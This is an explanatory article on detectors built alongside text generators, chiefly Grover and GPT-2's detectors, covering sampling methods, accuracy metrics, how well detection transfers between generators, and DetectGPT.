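# Building detectors alongside generative models: machine-generated fake news and the decision to release

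## What a paired detector is

A generative model, or generator, is a program that learns from a large collection of text, images or sound and then produces more of the same kind. Some researchers who fear that their generator could do harm also build a detector for it, a classifier that estimates whether a generator made a given item. The best-known example dates from 2019, when two groups had each trained a model that could write passable news articles and had to decide what to do with it.

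On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers) trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses that worried it: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse and fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. In May, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence introduced Grover, a model that writes a whole fake article from a headline, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). Unlike OpenAI, they presented their model as a defence, because with further training it could also detect Grover's articles.

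### Why build the harmful model first

The justification comes from computer security, where defenders begin with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Zellers and colleagues describe theirs as a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants stories that spread or persuade, and that look real to both readers and the verifier. The verifier has to separate real stories from fake ones, and can learn from unlimited real news but only a few fakes by any one adversary. This imbalance is modeled on the position of a social media platform, which can train on the old stories of accounts it has blocked but has almost no stories from a newly opened account.

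In 2019 the shortage was even worse because, as far as the team knew, people wrote most online disinformation by hand. Anyone who wanted to study machine-written propaganda had to generate it themselves. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the most effective attacks would probably use very strong generators, so defenders should practise against the strongest one they could get.

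This reasoning holds only as far as the threat model matches the real attacker. Grover represents an attacker who generates an entire article from scratch. Zellers and colleagues named other attackers they had not studied, such as one who changes a few sentences in a genuine article or one who fabricates comments, images or video.

### How a language model chooses words

GPT-2 and Grover are both language models. Such a model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole document is the product of these steps:

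p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The conversion from scores to probabilities has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case of a customer-support program with only four possible next tokens.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
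|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

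Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 and T = 1, the program above would choose between looking up the order (0.759) and escalating the case (0.241). Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities total at least p. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens total only 0.839, so top-p sampling also keeps the third and removes only the denial.

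Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. When they searched for the most probable continuation, GPT-2 repeated the same phrase over and over, and when they sampled from the full distribution, it wrote gibberish. They blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together come up often enough to make a text incoherent. Keeping a fixed number of tokens, k, cuts this tail badly because the number of sensible next words varies, whereas top-p adapts to that variation. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one token holds about 99% of the probability after "2 + 2 =", while dozens of foods could follow "I enjoy eating".

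The sampling method matters for detection because it leaves a trace in the text. Human writers occasionally use words to which the model assigns very low probability. A generator that excludes such words from sampling never does, and a detector can pick up their absence over a long article.

### How a detector learns, and how to score it

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Zellers and colleagues trained theirs on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 Grover-written articles. For each article, the classifier computes the probability that a machine wrote it, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the correct label more probable. The team set aside 2,000 other articles for choosing settings and 8,000 for the final test, because success on articles the classifier has already seen is weak evidence that it will succeed on new ones.

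*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes three kinds of text detector. The simplest learns from scratch, for instance from the frequencies of words and word pairs. The second uses an existing language model, without further training, to calculate how probable the text is. The most complex is a language model trained further on labelled examples, like the Grover team's detector. Using a generator to detect its own output, with or without further training, is called self-detection.

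Suppose a detector examines 100 machine-written and 100 human-written articles, and flags 90 of the machine-written ones and 5 of the human-written ones. Its true positive rate, the share of machine-written articles it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of human-written articles it wrongly flags, is 5%. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (90 + 95) / 200, or 92.5%. On a balanced test like this one, coin-flipping would have an expected accuracy of 50%.

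All three figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more misses. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over every threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine-made item above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three machine-made articles score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two human ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one machine-made and one human article. The machine-made article scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

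Google's *Classification*, a page of the company's machine-learning course, recommends AUROC for comparing models on roughly balanced data. But two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of machine-made items at a low false positive rate. For example, detectors A and B could both have an AUROC of 0.75. A scores half of the machine-made items above every human item and cannot distinguish the other half from human work. B scores half of the human items below every machine-made item and cannot distinguish the other half from machine work. If neither may flag more than 1% of human items, A catches about half of the machine-made items and B catches 2%. For this reason *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, puts the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate first and AUROC second. It cites the harm of false accusations, including a bias against people who write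 English as a second language.

The last quantity, the base rate, is a property of the world. It is the share of machine-made items among everything the detector checks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human-written ones. It then flags 90 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about 85% of the articles it flags are human-written. Its accuracy is still about 95%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

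### The definition and its neighbours

A paired detector is a detector that a generator's makers build, or help others build, to recognise that generator's output. They can help by publishing samples, as OpenAI did in May 2019 when it released about 250,000 pieces of GPT-2 text for each combination of model size and sampling setting so that outsiders could study detection. The makers' main advantage is that they can produce unlimited labelled examples under any sampling method. They also have the generator's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

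A paired detector can be built from the generator itself or from a different model. Grover served as its own detector. For GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector from RoBERTa, a language model that has a different architecture and does not generate text.

A paired detector differs from several related defences. A fact-checker, human or automatic, looks for evidence for or against a claim, whoever wrote it. A generator can be trained to refuse to write the article, but this protection exists only in that copy of the model, so someone who has the weights can train it away. A paired detector examines text after it has been written, wherever it turns up. Provenance data is a label attached to a file that records where the file came from. Software has to attach the label and every later copy has to keep it, whereas a detector needs only the content. Watermarks are a borderline case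 because they are also found in the content itself, but the generator adds them as a hidden signal for a matching program to find, while ordinary paired detectors rely on unintended traces.

Platforms also judge the account behind a text. Solaiman and colleagues mention how long a user took to write a message and how many accounts share an IP address. These signals work equally well against human and machine propaganda.

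### A true article by a machine, a false article by a person

In the Grover team's threat model, the verifier separates real news from fake, but in their experiment the labels were "Human" and "Machine". The two tasks were equivalent in the test only because every human article counted as real and every machine article as fake. Outside the test, a perfect detector of machine authorship will flag an accurate article that a machine wrote and pass a fabricated article that a person wrote. Zellers and colleagues recognized this problem. Their training data already included sites that automatically filled templates with genuine financial news, and they acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on statistical features of the text and made little use of evidence.

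Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, used Grover's own detector to compare detecting false text with detecting machine-written text. They had Grover answer questions about CNN articles, marked each answer true or false by hand, and retrained the detector to tell the false answers from the true ones. It reached 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always picking the more common label. Even 71% overstates its ability to detect falsehood, because longer answers have more room for an error, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. On answers of up to ten words, the detector reached 62%. Accuracy rose to 83% when the task was to tell Grover's answers from human ones, and the detector could spot a single machine-written sentence at the end of a long newspaper article 95% of the time.

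The same team also reversed two statements in each of a set of New York Times articles, leaving everything else as the journalists wrote it. These articles closely resemble false stories written by a person, and the detector scored 53% on them, barely better than chance. Schuster and colleagues explain both results by style. People tend to write differently when they lie, but a language model writes the same way whether a sentence is true or false, so a classifier that relies on style has no signal to use. Looking things up did help on the question-answering task. A volunteer who saw only the text scored 0.68 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed fakes against false accusations, close to the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, scored 0.84. With one person per condition and about 100 examples, the size of the difference is uncertain.

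Conversely, a detector trained to identify false articles can learn to identify machine-written ones instead. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on true human articles, false human articles and false articles by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, one of the best classifiers caught 99.9% of the machine-written fakes and 78% of the human ones. On a small set of political stories, another caught 99% of the machine-written fakes and 30% of the human ones. The classifiers also did much worse on true articles that ChatGPT had rephrased than on the originals, tending to label the rephrased versions fake. Every machine-written article in the training data was false, so machine style reliably indicated a false article, and Su and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on it.

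How much this matters depends on who else uses the generator. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, gives the example of a real victim who uses a language model to translate a plea for help or correct its grammar. A platform that rejected every machine-written post would block that plea but allow false rumours written by people. Machine authorship is good evidence of deception only when honest writers don't use the generator, or when the deception is about who wrote the text, as when a program impersonates a particular journalist. Schuster and colleagues considered detectors of style effective against such impersonation.

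## Grover, a fake-news generator used as its own detector

People who make up news mostly want advertising revenue or influence, and both require control over what the story is about. GPT-2 gave them little control in early 2019, because a user could only type an opening and let the model continue. Zellers and colleagues expected an arms race between adversary and verifier, in which practice against a clumsy adversary would be of little use. So they built Grover, a generator that an adversary could steer, and measured how well several detectors, including Grover itself, caught its articles.

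### How Grover writes an article

Besides its body, a news article has a website (the domain), a date, authors and a headline. Grover models all five fields together:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

As in any language model, this probability is a product of one-token probabilities, so the fields need an order. If they always came in the order above, Grover could write a body to fit a headline but not a headline to fit a body. If they could come in any order, it would have to learn 5! = 120 orders. The team instead divided each training article's fields at random into two groups, kept the standard order within each group, and trained Grover to predict the first group and then the second. Five fields can be divided in only 2⁵ = 32 ways, and these cover every case in which a user supplies some fields and wants the rest. The team also left out single fields 10% of the time, and everything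 except the body 35% of the time, so that Grover could work from incomplete information.

To get a missing field, the user supplies the others. The program adds a token marking the start of the missing field, and Grover writes until it produces the token marking its end. In the team's example, an adversary supplies the domain of *Wired*, a date and a headline claiming that vaccines cause autism. Grover generates the body and an author, then replaces the headline with a more realistic one.

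The training data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team extracted articles from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexes and called the collection RealNews. It is 120 gigabytes uncompressed. The team used articles from December 2016 to March 2019 for training and articles from April 2019 for testing. Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Base (124 million parameters), Large (355 million) and Mega (1.5 billion). Training Mega took two weeks and cost $25,000 by the team's estimate.

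A standard measure of a language model is its perplexity on a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

A model that had to choose among ten equally likely tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. On the bodies of the April articles, Grover-Mega reached 8.7 when given the other four fields. Those fields lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9, depending on model size. The two smaller GPT-2 models had perplexities more than 5 points higher than Grovers of the same size, which is unsurprising, since GPT-2 had trained on web pages of every kind.

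### How readers rated its propaganda

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated 400 articles from 1 to 3 on style, whether the content made sense, and overall trustworthiness. Three workers rated each article. A hundred articles came from reputable news sites and a hundred from propaganda sites such as Infowars and Natural News. Grover-Mega wrote the other 200, half from the metadata of the reputable articles and half from the metadata of the propaganda.

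The workers rated Grover's news below the human news but its propaganda above the human propaganda. Average trustworthiness rose from 2.19 for the original propaganda to 2.42 for Grover's versions (significant at the 1% level). Zellers and colleagues call this rewriting, although Grover worked only from the metadata, generating a new article and then a new headline. They also checked whether Grover's propaganda scored higher because it ignored the original headline. Workers scored the match between headline and body at 2.64 out of 3 for the machine propaganda and 2.85 for the human propaganda, so Grover had mostly kept to the subject.

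The rise in trustworthiness is harder to interpret. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, suspected that they were fooled more by style than by content, and argued that a person who wrote propaganda in the style of the New York Times might score just as well. In their reply, the team agreed that the question emphasised style, and added that the workers had found the content of human and machine propaganda equally sensible. The team had also kept propaganda sites out of Grover's training data, so it had learned to write only from ordinary news.

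Rowan Zellers gave McQuater (2020) a similar explanation in *Machine wars*, saying that many disinformation sites lack credibility because of their style, which uses lots of capital letters. This fits an example the team published, in which Grover rewrote a Natural News article against water fluoridation in the style of the Huffington Post. The new version opens by calling fluoride the "gold standard" in tooth care and goes on to link it to tooth decay and cancer. It sounds more like journalism than the original, but a campaigner against fluoride might not want to publish it.

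The ratings also do not measure persuasion. The workers knew that some articles might be untrue, a possibility that people reading a news feed do not have in mind. Running Facebook advertisements and counting the clicks would have been a more realistic test, but the team ruled it out on ethical grounds.

### Turning the generator into a detector

A language model already computes most of what a classifier needs. For each token in a text, Grover computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on that token and on all the earlier ones. When it generates, it converts the latest hidden state into a score for every possible next token. A detector needs only two scores, one for "Human" and one for "Machine". The team made the conversion as follows:

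1. They took the weights that Grover had after 700,000 training steps. The generator that played the adversary had the weights from step 800,000.
2. They put a special classification token at the end of each article. Since Grover works from left to right, the hidden state at this last token can draw on the whole article.
3. They added a linear layer, which computes two weighted sums of the numbers in that hidden state. These are the scores s_H (human) and s_M (machine). The probability that a machine wrote the article is exp(s_M) / (exp(s_H) + exp(s_M)).
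4. They trained the network on the 10,000 labelled articles, going through the set ten times. The penalty for each article was −log(probability of the correct label). A detector that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 pays 2.3. The team added half of the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, so the detector went on practising as a language model.

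All the articles in this experiment were from April 2019, after the training data ended, so the detector could not have memorized the human-written ones.

The team used the earlier weights in step 1 to keep the overlap between generator and detector small. One reviewer reasonably doubted that it was small, because the two shared seven eighths of their training. The team conceded that overlap is hard to measure, but pointed to the tests in which generator and detector were Grovers of different sizes, which share no weights.

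### Size against size

Zellers and colleagues tested the detectors in two ways. In the unpaired test, the detector labels a single article as human or machine-made. In the paired test, it scores two articles with the same metadata, one human and one machine-made, and is correct if it gives the machine-made one the higher machine probability. Paired accuracy is therefore similar to AUROC, but AUROC compares every machine-made article with every human one.

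The paired test is easier because it needs no threshold. Suppose a detector gives a machine-made article a 0.4 probability of being machine-made and its human counterpart 0.1. It gets the pair right, but it would label the machine-made article human in an unpaired test with a threshold of 0.5. Grover-Mega scored 97.4% on pairs that included its own articles and 92.0% on single ones. A platform receives articles one at a time, so the unpaired results are the relevant ones.

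For comparison, the team trained GPT-2, BERT and FastText as detectors on the same articles. BERT is a Google model that uses the words on both sides of a gap and is built to classify text, not write it. FastText is a small program that uses only the words and short word sequences in a text. For each combination of generator and detector, the team tried six top-p thresholds from 0.9 to 1 and reported results for the one that was hardest for the detector on the validation articles.

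| Detector | Parameters | Articles by Grover-Mega (1.5 billion) | Articles by Grover-Large (355 million) | Articles by Grover-Base (124 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 92.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 80.8% | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 73.1% | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 70.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
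| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.2% | 76.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 66.2% | 71.9% | 83.5% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.6% | 69.7% |

When Grover checks articles written by a Grover of the same size, its accuracy is around 90% at all three sizes. Accuracy drops to 80.8% when Grover-Large checks articles by the larger Grover-Mega, and rises to 98.5% when Mega checks articles by Large. With 8,000 test articles, random variation in the choice of articles would typically shift these figures by half a percentage point or less.

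The paper's abstract compares Grover's 92% with 73% for the best other detector, BERT-Large. The version of Grover that scored 92%, Grover-Mega, is more than four times the size of BERT-Large. Grover-Large, which is about as big as BERT-Large, scores 80.8%, so about 11 of the 19 points come from using a bigger detector and about 8 from using Grover instead of BERT. Among the smallest versions, Grover's lead over BERT on Mega's articles is 3 points. The team could not test a rival of Mega's size because OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2.

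GPT-2 has the same architecture as Grover and also works from left to right, yet at 355 million parameters it scored 70.1% on Mega's articles, almost 11 points below Grover-Large and slightly below BERT-Large. Being a generator was evidently not enough to match Grover, which, unlike GPT-2, had been trained on news. The team had given BERT extra training on RealNews to make the comparison fairer, but only for 50,000 steps of 256 passages each. Grover, at 512 passages a step, had trained on 28 times as many passages by step 700,000.

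Zellers and colleagues concluded that a good detector needs the same inductive bias as the generator, meaning the same built-in tendencies in how it models text. The NeurIPS reviewer who had questioned the ratings summarized the finding as "it takes a thief to catch a thief". The reviewer expected a GPT-2 trained on RealNews to detect its own articles better than a Grover trained on something else, and noted that the paper had tested the idea only with Grover as the generator. OpenAI's results for GPT-2, published later in 2019, pointed to the opposite conclusion.

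### Adversaries the detector has not met

In the experiments above, the detector was trained on 5,000 articles by the same adversary it would face. The team next tested the case where a platform has only a few such articles. The adversary was still Grover-Mega, with a top-p threshold of 0.96 that was treated as unknown to the detector. A detector trained on only those few articles stayed at around 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The team then added articles by the weaker Grover-Large, written at random thresholds between 0.9 and 1, to bring the total to 5,000. With between 16 and 256 articles from the true adversary, accuracy was about 78%. It approached 92% as the true adversary's share grew, and reached 98% in a further experiment with more than 5,000 examples.

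A defender can therefore achieve much of the possible accuracy by training a detector on articles from a weaker relative of the adversary's model, which is also part of the team's case for giving other researchers a generator. The remaining 14 points depended on thousands of the adversary's own articles. A platform can collect those only after it has identified the adversary's accounts, and by then the articles have been in circulation. The weaker model in this experiment also had the same architecture and training data as the adversary's.

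In their reply to the reviewers, the team reported one test on a generator from outside the Grover family. Grover detected news written by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without any training on GPT-2's output, compared with Grover-Mega's 92% on its own articles. One likely reason for the difference is that the 92% comes from the threshold that was hardest for the detector, whereas OpenAI had published its GPT-2 samples without trying to make them hard to detect.

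One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that it risked conflating "fake text" with "fake news". The team answered that, in another experiment, Grover could also separate human-written real news from human-written propaganda with 98% accuracy. The meta-review, which weighs the individual reviews, made the same objection. In the rating study, however, "propaganda" meant anything from a handful of websites. If the labels in this experiment worked the same way, a detector could score well by learning the house style of those sites. That explanation is plausible because Grover's detector performed near chance when Schuster and colleagues reversed facts in New York Times articles without changing the style.

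### Why Grover recognises its own articles

The team's explanation combines two flaws in machine-written text. Reducing one of them makes the other worse.

The first is exposure bias. In training, Grover always predicted the next token of a human-written article, but when it generates, it has to continue its own text. An odd word makes the context slightly unlike the training data, so the next prediction is less reliable and another odd word is more likely. To look for this, Zellers and colleagues measured Grover-Mega's perplexity at each position in an article. Text sampled from the full distribution had a higher perplexity than human text, and the gap widened towards the end of the article. At a threshold of p = 0.96, perplexity was lower and rose less. Holtzman and colleagues had found a similar gap in GPT-2, which assigned lower probability to its own untruncated text than to human text.

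Researchers have disputed whether such errors build on each other. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch between training and generation reduces quality somewhat, but that the loss is limited and does not grow as the preceding text gets longer. Language models seem able to recover from earlier mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) concluded instead that errors do accumulate. If a model makes an average error of ε per step and the errors do not build on each other, its total error over l steps is l × ε. A total that grows faster than this is a sign of accumulation.

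A detector can work in either case. Even if machine text differs from human text by the same small amount throughout, a longer article gives the detector more evidence. The Grover team found longer articles easier to classify.

Truncation keeps the odd words out, but it leaves the other flaw, an empty tail. Top-p sampling with p = 0.96 removes the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 4% of the probability at each step. People do use such words from time to time. If Grover's probabilities matched human usage exactly, each word by a person would have a chance of about p of falling inside the limit, and the chance that all n words of a text did so would be

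pⁿ

For a 100-word text this is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%, and for 500 words it is about 1 in 700 million. Even at p = 0.98, a 500-word human text would stay inside the limit only about once in 24,000, while a text by the generator always does.

The formula somewhat overstates the effect, because the tokens that top-p sampling keeps usually hold more than p of the total probability. Where a single token has 99% of the probability, a person's next word is among the kept tokens 99% of the time, not 96%. The chance that every word in a person's text is among the kept tokens still shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

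A detector can identify the empty tail only if it can estimate roughly where the tail begins, which depends on the generator's own probabilities. A Grover detector's probabilities are similar to the generator's, but BERT's differ, so the words BERT rates as improbable are not quite the ones Grover leaves out. Zellers and colleagues suggest this may be why BERT scored lower. In support, they note that the threshold at which detection was hardest was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for Grover-Large.

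This evidence is indirect. Zellers and colleagues did not test whether the detector's classifications change when the tail is filled in, and they wrote only that Grover "might be" the best detector because it is best at locating the tail. One reviewer complained that the analysis never showed how the detector tells the two kinds of text apart. Grover's much longer training on news could also account for some of its lead over BERT.

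The experiments support the claim that the two flaws trade off. Detection accuracy was high both when the team sampled without truncation and when they truncated heavily. It was lowest in between, at thresholds from about 0.92 to 0.98 depending on the detector, but even there Grover-Mega detected its own articles with 92% accuracy.

Two later studies suggest that this range is specific to Grover and its detectors. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) presents a detector that measures how predictability varies within a text. On Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model more than five times the size of Grover-Mega, the detector's accuracy stayed between 93% and 97% at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.95. With only 100 texts at each threshold, differences that small could be due to chance. According to the study, accuracy stays high because truncation removes improbable words without reproducing the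 irregularity of human writing.

In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) varied the sampling method much more widely. They had a smaller Llama model answer the same 2,000 prompts under 37 settings. In the worst case, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.01, meaning that the detector rated almost every human text as more machine-like than almost every machine text. AUROC fell most for detectors that use no labelled examples, so the result does not apply directly to a trained detector like Grover's. Some settings also produced nonsense, which would be useless as propaganda. Even so, a detector's score under one sampling method is a poor guide to its score under another.

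### The conditions behind the 92%

The main experiment used only news articles, each with a body written entirely by a person or entirely by Grover. Articles ran to as many as 1,024 tokens, and their length made detection easier. In The Gradient, Zellers cited an earlier benchmark from the team, on which the best classifiers struggled to spot machine-written endings only when the endings were at most two sentences long. The result for full articles therefore gives little reason to expect similar accuracy on comments or short posts.

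The adversary had few ways to evade the detector. It could choose among six thresholds, but the detector then trained on articles written at the chosen one, and the adversary could not respond. The team tried one other way of making articles harder to detect, but found that it worked poorly on long texts. On its project page, *Grover* (2019), the team warned that the detector was not a panacea, that its performance might degrade in practice, and that misses and false accusations both have serious consequences.

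The test set was also half machine-generated, unlike any real news feed in 2019. The paper reports only overall accuracy, but if the detector misclassified 8% of both human-written and machine-generated articles, and only 1% of the articles in a feed were machine-generated, people would have written about nine in ten of the articles it flagged. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles as they arrive, as YouTube scans videos for pornography, but they wanted people to stay involved in the decisions because the detector could flag real news.

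## Whether the generator makes the best detector

Zellers and colleagues concluded from Grover's results that a good detector has to model language in the same way as the generator. If they were right, the best detector for a dangerous model could come only from someone who had that model or a closely related one. A generator should also recognise its own text better than an unrelated model of the same size does. Grover's results could not settle whether this was true, because Grover had been trained on news for much longer than the models it beat. OpenAI made a similar comparison with GPT-2 later in 2019, and the unrelated model detected GPT-2's text better than GPT-2 did.

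### Three detectors for GPT-2

OpenAI's simplest detector counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text, without using GPT-2's probabilities. It gave more weight to those that appear in few other texts, a scheme known as TF-IDF, and used logistic regression to turn the weighted counts into a probability that a machine wrote the text. Clark, Radford and Wu released this detector in May 2019 along with the GPT-2 samples, and reported its accuracy on all four sizes of GPT-2. Each test set was half GPT-2 text and half text from WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI had used to train the model.

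| Parameters of GPT-2 | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Accuracy on top-k text (k = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

On text sampled from the full distribution, the detector's accuracy fell by 14 points between the smallest model and the largest, but on top-k text it fell by only 4. Top-k sampling removes the less likely words, which changes the vocabulary enough for a word count to detect. Clark and colleagues found too few proper nouns and too many pronouns in top-k text. The detector did worse on short texts. After OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, accuracy on top-k text dropped from 92.7% to 70.2%. The reviews were shorter than the web pages, but that explained only about half of the drop.

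The second detector was GPT-2 itself, without further training. It added up the log probabilities that GPT-2 gave to each token and compared the total with a threshold. Solaiman and colleagues report that the largest GPT-2 reached between 83% and 85% accuracy on top-k text, well short of the 93% from counting words. The exact probabilities behind a text were evidently of little use once the detector had added them up. GPT-2 gave top-k text a higher probability than human text, but gave text sampled from the full distribution a lower one.

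Clark and colleagues also tested how well GPT-2 models of different sizes detected one another's text. The results fit poorly with the Grover team's claim. On top-k text, the smallest model detected the largest model's output as well as the largest model did, and the largest model was rather poor at detecting the smallest model's output. Bigger models were better detectors only for text sampled from the full distribution.

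For the third detector, Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on labelled examples. RoBERTa learns by filling gaps in a text from the words on both sides, and does not generate text. It detected the largest GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy, and was consistently more accurate than a GPT-2 of equivalent size given the same kind of training. Solaiman and colleagues called this "in part contrary" to the Grover result. They attributed it to RoBERTa's ability to read in both directions, which a generator lacks because it has to predict each word from the earlier ones alone.

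The two results are compatible if familiarity with the kind of text matters more than similarity to the generator. In OpenAI's comparison, neither model had an advantage like Grover's long training on news, because GPT-2 had trained on WebText and RoBERTa's training data included a public imitation of WebText. Without that difference, RoBERTa, which could read text in both directions, was the better detector.

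When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it judged that 95% accuracy was too low for a detector to be used alone, and recommended combining it with metadata, human judgment and public education.

### What transfers from one kind of text to another

The 95% also depended on the training examples. Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on twelve kinds of GPT-2 text, one for each combination of four model sizes and three sampling methods (temperature 1, top-k with k = 40, and top-p). They tested each detector on all twelve kinds. Every test used 5,000 pages from WebText and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, each 510 tokens long.

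The detector trained on top-p text from the largest model scored between 94% and 97% on every test. The one trained on top-k text from the same model scored 99% on top-k text from every model size, but between 63% and 74% on top-p text. On text from the full distribution it scored about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The likely reason is that the top-p examples were more varied. OpenAI drew the threshold p at random between 0.8 and 1 for each sample, so the training text ranged from heavily truncated to barely truncated. A detector trained only on top-k text can score 99% by relying on the absence of words that truncation removes. Text sampled from the full distribution contains those words, so the detector classifies it as human.

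Detectors also transferred less well from small models to large ones than from large to small. A detector trained on top-p text from the smallest GPT-2 was about 79% accurate on text from the largest, while one trained on the largest was 97% accurate on text from the smallest. Detector builders would therefore benefit from samples from the strongest version of a generator, produced under many sampling settings. Training on samples of different lengths also made the detector markedly better on short texts, and its accuracy passed 90% at about 70 English words.

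In *Real or Fake?* (2019), Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues at Facebook AI Research studied how well detectors transfer between generators. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary, the detectors transferred well to generators of similar size trained on similar data, and much worse to generators trained on different data. The best detector, which started from an existing language model, reached 93.8% in a test with ten fakes to choose from. Unlike OpenAI, Bakhtin and colleagues found a simple linear classifier less effective than an untrained language model's probabilities, so the ranking of the simplest methods depends on the set-up.

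Grover worked much better on some versions of GPT-2 that others had trained further than on others. Solaiman and colleagues cite two examples. Adelani and colleagues used Grover to detect machine-written Amazon reviews with 97% accuracy. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on extremist writing, and Grover caught only a small percentage of that model's output, although it almost never flagged human text. The Middlebury team thought Grover could still be useful, since even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion.

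### Comparing a text with its own rewrites

The total probability of a text is a crude measure because it also depends on the subject. A person writing about something routine will produce probable text, and a generator writing about something obscure will produce improbable text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, reduced this problem without any training by comparing a text with slightly altered versions of itself. They hypothesized that a generator's own wording sits near a local peak of its probability function, so almost any rewording lowers the probability. Rewording a person's text may raise or lower the probability, because the original wording has no special relation to the model's peaks.

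The method works as follows:

1. Mask random two-word spans in the passage x until about 15% of the words are hidden.
2. Have a gap-filling model (they used Google's T5) fill the gaps, which gives a rewrite x̃. Repeat to get k rewrites, typically 100.
3. Have the suspected generator compute the log probability of the original and of every rewrite.
4. Calculate the perturbation discrepancy:

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × [log p(x̃₁) + … + log p(x̃ₖ)]

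5. Divide d(x) by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities, and flag the passage if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a passage has a log probability of −300, and its rewrites average −312 with a standard deviation of 4. Its score is 12 / 4 = 3, which suggests that a machine wrote it. Another passage has a log probability of −330, and its rewrites average −331 with the same standard deviation, so its score is only 0.25.

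Mitchell and colleagues show that d(x) approximates a measure of curvature. Let f be the log probability. For a small step z, the quantity f(x + z) + f(x − z) − 2f(x) approximates the second derivative of f in the direction of z, which is negative on top of a hill. Averaging over random steps that are equally likely in opposite directions gives

f(x) − average of f(x + z) ≈ −½ × tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian matrix, is the sum of the second derivatives in all directions. The left side has the same form as d(x), with the rewrites as the random steps. Text does not vary continuously, so the derivation treats each rewrite as a small step in a space of meanings.

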